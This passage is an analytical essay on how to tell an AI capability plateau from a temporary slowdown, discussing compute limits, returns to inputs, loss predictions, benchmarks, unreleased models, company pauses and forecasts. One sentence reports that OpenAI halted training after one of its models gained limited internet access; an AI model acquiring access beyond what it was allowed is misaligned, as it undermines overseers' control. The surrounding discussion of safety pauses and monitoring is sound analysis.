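where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on up to 700 watts, or about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum.

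Conventional chips will reach practical limits much sooner. Anson Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that these chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors available then. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, that would take about 16 years.

Moving data between chips may limit training runs first. In 2024 Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that a three-month run of more than about 10^28 operations would start to waste much of its computing power waiting for data, and that a run of more than about 10^31 would be infeasible. Different network shapes or training settings could raise these limits. Even the lower limit is a hundred times the number of operations used to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

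The brain suggests that general intelligence needs much less energy and computation. It runs on about 20 watts. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at that rate a person would reach adulthood and professional skill on about 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the 10^26 that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. The comparison leaves out the work evolution did in designing the brain. But if Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right, today's chips already have enough raw power for a human-level mind, and AI lacks a way to learn as efficiently as people do.

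## Which indicators would separate a plateau from a temporary slowdown?

The clearest sign of a plateau would be several leading AI companies putting more into training and research while none of their models, released or unreleased, improved much. No single measurement can show all of that, so observers need several indicators. As of December 2026, none of the seven below points to a plateau, although outsiders can only partly measure some of them.

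### Inputs and returns

A trend can slow because developers put in less, or because they get less for what they put in. Falling returns are evidence of a plateau, while falling inputs usually aren't. For any period,

returns = progress / number of times the input doubled

Suppose a company doubles its training computing power twice in a year and its best score rises by 12 points, a return of 6 points per doubling. If the score rises by only 6 points the next year because the company could double its computing power only once, progress has halved but the return hasn't changed. If the company again doubled its computing power twice but gained only 6 points, the return has also halved.

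This indicator would have correctly signaled a temporary slowdown for solar modules in the mid-2000s, when the missing input was purified silicon. It would have signaled a plateau for drug research before 2010, since companies spent more every decade without getting more approvals.

AI's inputs are still growing fast, and the returns on them seem to have risen. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. In a passage dprkay quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speedup.

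The evidence from inside OpenAI is more mixed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers use about ten times as many tokens as in July and that each contributor changes about eight times as many lines of code, yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This may be because returns to AI help are starting to fall, but experiments also need chips, which tokens can't replace, and each experiment may now be larger or better chosen.

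Token spending can't keep growing at its current pace. According to dprkay, it doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks the company can afford only a few more doublings. If progress slows when this spending levels off, the most likely cause will be the end of that spending growth.

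### Predicted and actual loss

Before an expensive training run, developers train much smaller models, fit a scaling law to the results and use it to predict the large model's loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Under the invented scaling law used earlier, ten times the computing power should reduce the loss from 1.000 to 0.854. A loss of 0.95 would clearly miss that prediction. One miss suggests a fault that engineers can probably fix, such as bad data or unstable training. Repeated misses at several companies would suggest that the method was failing earlier than the law implied.

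Progress could also plateau even if every training run matches the scaling law's prediction, because the predicted curve flattens as loss approaches its floor. A match shows that training worked, but the predicted improvement may be too small to justify the cost of the run.

Companies rarely publish their predictions, so outsiders can't count how many were wrong. But outsiders can see that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau in pretraining.

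Loss may soon become harder to interpret. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. Loss could then stay flat because companies chose to keep it there. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Capability could therefore rise while loss stayed flat, and loss could drop suddenly when companies moved past the limit.

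### One developer or all of them

If every developer slows at once, the cause may be the method they share, whereas a slowdown at only one is more likely to come from its own engineering or decisions. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 while Anthropic's kept falling, so comparing the two would have correctly suggested a problem at OpenAI.

Speed-ups need the same check. The November 2026 comparison by nostalgebraist shows OpenAI roughly doubling its pace in 2024 and Anthropic doing so in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up is visible even in the scores of its public models. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up. Now that both have, it is again improving faster and has caught up.

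Each company therefore sped up once, and the two speed-ups did not compound to make the frontier four times as fast as the original trend. Nostalgebraist questions whether coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, since nobody credited them with OpenAI's earlier one.

A slowdown in the top score could be just as misleading. If the leading company stops improving, the top score stays flat until a rival catches up. A rival that is 8 points behind and gains 16 points a year needs six months to catch up, and the top score would stay flat for that time even though the rival had never slowed down.

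A simultaneous slowdown across AI companies would not prove a plateau either. They buy chips and memory from the same few suppliers, so a shortage could slow all of them together. An observer has to check the companies' inputs before attributing the slowdown to the method.

### Tests with room at the top

METR's older tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026, but on harder ones Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid gains in November.

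If scores also stall on a test with plenty of room for improvement, saturation can't be the reason. The flat scores on PASCAL VOC in 2011 and 2012 would therefore have been a good warning about the limits of hand-designed features.

WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a useful indicator because it limits attempts and tools in ways that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Its scores were still rising in April, which doesn't look like a plateau. But the lack of acceleration suggests that some of the recent speedup on other measures depends on the conditions developers train for.

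Good new tests are becoming expensive. Timing people on fifty 32-hour tasks could cost more than a million dollars, so researchers may lose the ability to measure progress long before progress stops. A slowdown also might not show up in ECI scores, which dprkay suspects may tend to form straight lines because test makers respond to new models and developers respond to new tests.

### Work that a program can't grade

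If the present method can't go much further than tasks a computer can check, models would keep improving at mathematics and programming but stop improving at open-ended work that people have to judge. In a temporary slowdown, progress on open-ended work might lag for a while and then catch up.

Computer chess in the 1990s would have given a bad reading, since the programs improved at nothing except chess.

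In late 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models came much closer to producing useful ones than models from a year earlier. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

The strongest evidence for a more pessimistic reading is Naam's finding that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew slowly, but four months at one company is too short to show a lasting difference. He also notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot check whether its models do better. If the gap between benchmarks and real work kept widening for another year at several companies, that would be serious evidence that the present method was levelling off on the abilities that general intelligence requires.

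### Gains from new techniques

Once a method reaches its limit, refining it should no longer improve results, as was nearly the case with Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition in the 2000s. Reasoning training, by contrast, raised OpenAI's ECI score by 22 points at about the same pretraining loss.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, show how to measure this for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical public recipe for building a model and a typical public dataset, then trained models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses aren't comparable when the training data differ. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold over the period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

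If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly 1.9-fold a year. A yearly figure falling towards 1 would mean new techniques had stopped helping. The experiment covered only public techniques and used at most 10^19 operations per run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, a threshold ten million times higher. Leading companies could repeat the experiment on a larger scale with their own techniques.

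New techniques were still adding gains in late 2026. OpenAI's loss had started falling again, and reinforcement learning was still raising scores. But dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training computing power can't double again. If that's right, future gains will have to come from more total computing power or from using it better.

### Unreleased models

Companies' unreleased models would be little better than their public ones if AI had reached a plateau, but clearly better if the companies were only slow to release new models.

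In November 2024, this indicator could have misled people who knew about the disappointing Orion model but not about o3, which OpenAI announced six weeks later. One weak unreleased model shows little unless outsiders know what else the company is training.

In late 2026 Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of the public trend. Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one jump, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The public models alone could support that explanation. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

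dprkay tried several other trend lines through the same data. A jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. All these readings show acceleration, but they differ on how much of it to expect in 2027.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted evidence that it says could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, even for people who saw it.

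### Pauses and delays

AI companies have begun slowing some of their work on purpose. These delays can make public scores look flat even though the method still works, so an observer has to know how long each delay lasts.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

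Anthropic introduced its measures in late November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the same kind of wait. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

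The last column of the table shows how many times the frontier time horizon would normally double during each delay, assuming one doubling every 3.6 months.

| Measure | Length | Normal progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pause in some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.13 doublings |
| OpenAI: pause in training and evaluating its strongest models | 11 days | 0.10 doublings |
| Anthropic: delay in pretraining its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 0.38 doublings |
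| Anthropic: wait before a new model helps with research | 14 days per model | 0.13 doublings |
| Anthropic: pause in general release | Until its filters improve | No fixed limit |

Even the six-week delay is too short to look like a plateau, since the normal scatter in the measurements is about half a doubling. The release pause could matter more, because if it lasted 3.6 months, Anthropic's public record would fall a full doubling behind its old trend, as if the company had made no progress. Other companies' releases would partly fill the gap.

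Training delays and waiting periods probably have only a small effect on research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group's model suggests that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's latest model, a 14-day waiting period delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day period delayed it by 126 (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The effect is limited because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

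The two-week wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay, probably because the wait applies to every new frontier model, while Anthropic delays pretraining only once and continues smaller experiments in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days far too short and compares them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

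Stronger measures to slow AI development could produce a long flat stretch in capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in capabilities research, so the cap would cut that research's computing power by more than three quarters without changing the company's total. Anyone who tracked only the total would wrongly conclude that returns to computing power had collapsed. They also propose audited reports of how companies use their computing power, which would prevent that mistake.

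Measurement can create gaps in the data. At the start of August, METR's public page of time horizons had nothing newer than 8 May. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the best models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. An evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and METR publishes its estimates only once a model is public.

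How researchers chart the time between releases can also affect whether progress appears to stall. Suppose the best score is 150 in one January and 160 the next, with no releases in between. Carrying the old score forward shows a year of no progress followed by a jump, while drawing a line between the two releases shows steady progress. Epoch AI tried both methods and reached the same broad conclusions. But researchers can't draw the line until the second release, so this method can't help them during the gap.

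### Official scenarios and forecasts

In early 2026, the OECD published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, which describes four scenarios the OECD considers plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, so they can be used to judge the level AI has reached. The best measured time horizon has more than doubled since February, so progress did not stall when the scenarios appeared, though it could still stall later at a higher level.

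The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, offers a similar range. It says progress could slow or plateau by 2030 (for instance, because of bottlenecks in data or energy), continue at its current rate, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. These examples suggest monitoring the supply of data and energy, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But under the definitions used here, an energy shortage would cause a temporary slowdown, since progress could resume once more power was available.

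Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, also uses "plateau" more loosely, for a lull that will probably end. He expects chips to keep getting cheaper during the lull, so progress could be explosive afterwards. For example, if today's language models had arrived when computing power was a hundred times cheaper, companies could have scaled them up much faster. He worries that policymakers would relax during the lull and stop trusting people who had warned about AI, so mistakenly announcing a plateau could do harm.

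Most forecasts are about when AI will reach some level, which makes a missed date hard to interpret. In 2024 Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, including writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI could do only seven, Marcus would win, but AI might still be improving quickly.

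Cotra's January forecast comes closer to a test for a plateau, because she gave a range as well as a median. For the time horizon at the end of 2026, her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. If progress had stopped that month, the horizon would have stayed at about five hours, far below her range.

A similar question for 2027 could be whether any model will have a time horizon of at least 54 hours by the end of the year, twice the November 2026 figure. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would be around 350 hours by then. Even at the older rate of seven months, it would be about 100. A result below 54 hours would show a severe slowdown, but forecasters would also need to check whether companies' computing power had grown and whether they had paused their work.

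### Putting the indicators together

| Indicator | If it is a plateau | If it is a temporary slowdown | Earlier case | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and returns | Inputs grow but gains shrink | An input falls or arrives late | Solar modules, mid-2000s: silicon was scarce | Inputs growing; returns steady or rising, with one flat measure at OpenAI |
| Predicted loss | Runs keep missing, or predicted gains become tiny | Engineers fix the misses | GPT-4: close to its prediction | Loss falling quickly; predictions mostly secret |
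| Developers | All slow, despite growing inputs | One slows, or all face the same shortage | OpenAI's pretraining, 2023–2025: Anthropic's loss kept falling | OpenAI and Anthropic both improving |
| Tests with room at the top | They stall too | They keep rising, or stall only until an input or repair arrives | PASCAL VOC, 2012: stalled at 41% | METR's harder tasks show rapid gains |
| Work that people judge | Stops improving | Lags, then catches up | Chess programs, 1990s: no gains outside chess | Well behind, but improving |
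| New techniques | Add less and less | One restarts progress | Reasoning training: 22 ECI points at similar loss | Still adding gains |
| Unreleased models | Little better than public ones | Clearly ahead if releases are the cause | OpenAI, late 2024: Orion weak, o3 strong | Ahead at Anthropic; most evidence redacted |

A rule for combining these readings needs to establish both that the pace of progress has changed and why. Anthropic's policy does this for acceleration. As Cotra explains, its threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than more computing power, be a plausible cause.

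The following rule for a plateau is a synthesis of the seven indicators. It is not a published standard, and its thresholds are matters of judgment. Calling a slowdown a plateau would be justified if all four conditions held for at least 18 months:

1. Leading developers at least tripled the computing power they used for training and capabilities research, and no pause or shortage explained the slowdown.
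2. The best models made less than a quarter of the progress that the old trend predicted, on at least two tests with room at the top. People judged the results of at least one of the tests.
3. This was true at every leading developer, and for unreleased models as well as public ones.
4. Large training runs missed their predicted loss or brought very little benefit, and no new technique restarted progress.

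The 18-month period guards against false alarms. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year before progress resumed, so a 12-month limit would have been risky. At 3.6 months per doubling, the old trend would produce five doublings in 18 months, and a trend at half that speed would produce 2.5. The rule requires fewer than 1.25, so a slowdown of that size would not trigger it.

If computing power had not grown, the slowdown would be a "stall", and the most likely cause would be a shortage of some input. If progress had stopped only on tasks graded by human judgment, the rule would not apply to AI as a whole. But that partial plateau would be strong evidence that the present method was not leading to general intelligence, even if coding scores kept rising.

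Under this rule, OpenAI's long flat stretch in pretraining would not have counted as a plateau, because Anthropic's loss kept falling and new techniques kept raising scores. Speech recognition might have counted as one by about 2010, if researchers' inputs had grown enough. That classification would have been right for Gaussian mixtures but a poor forecast for speech recognition as a whole, because neural networks restarted progress a year later.

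METR was still measuring rapid gains in November 2026. Even if progress had stopped immediately afterward, it would have been too early under the rule to call it a plateau before May 2028.
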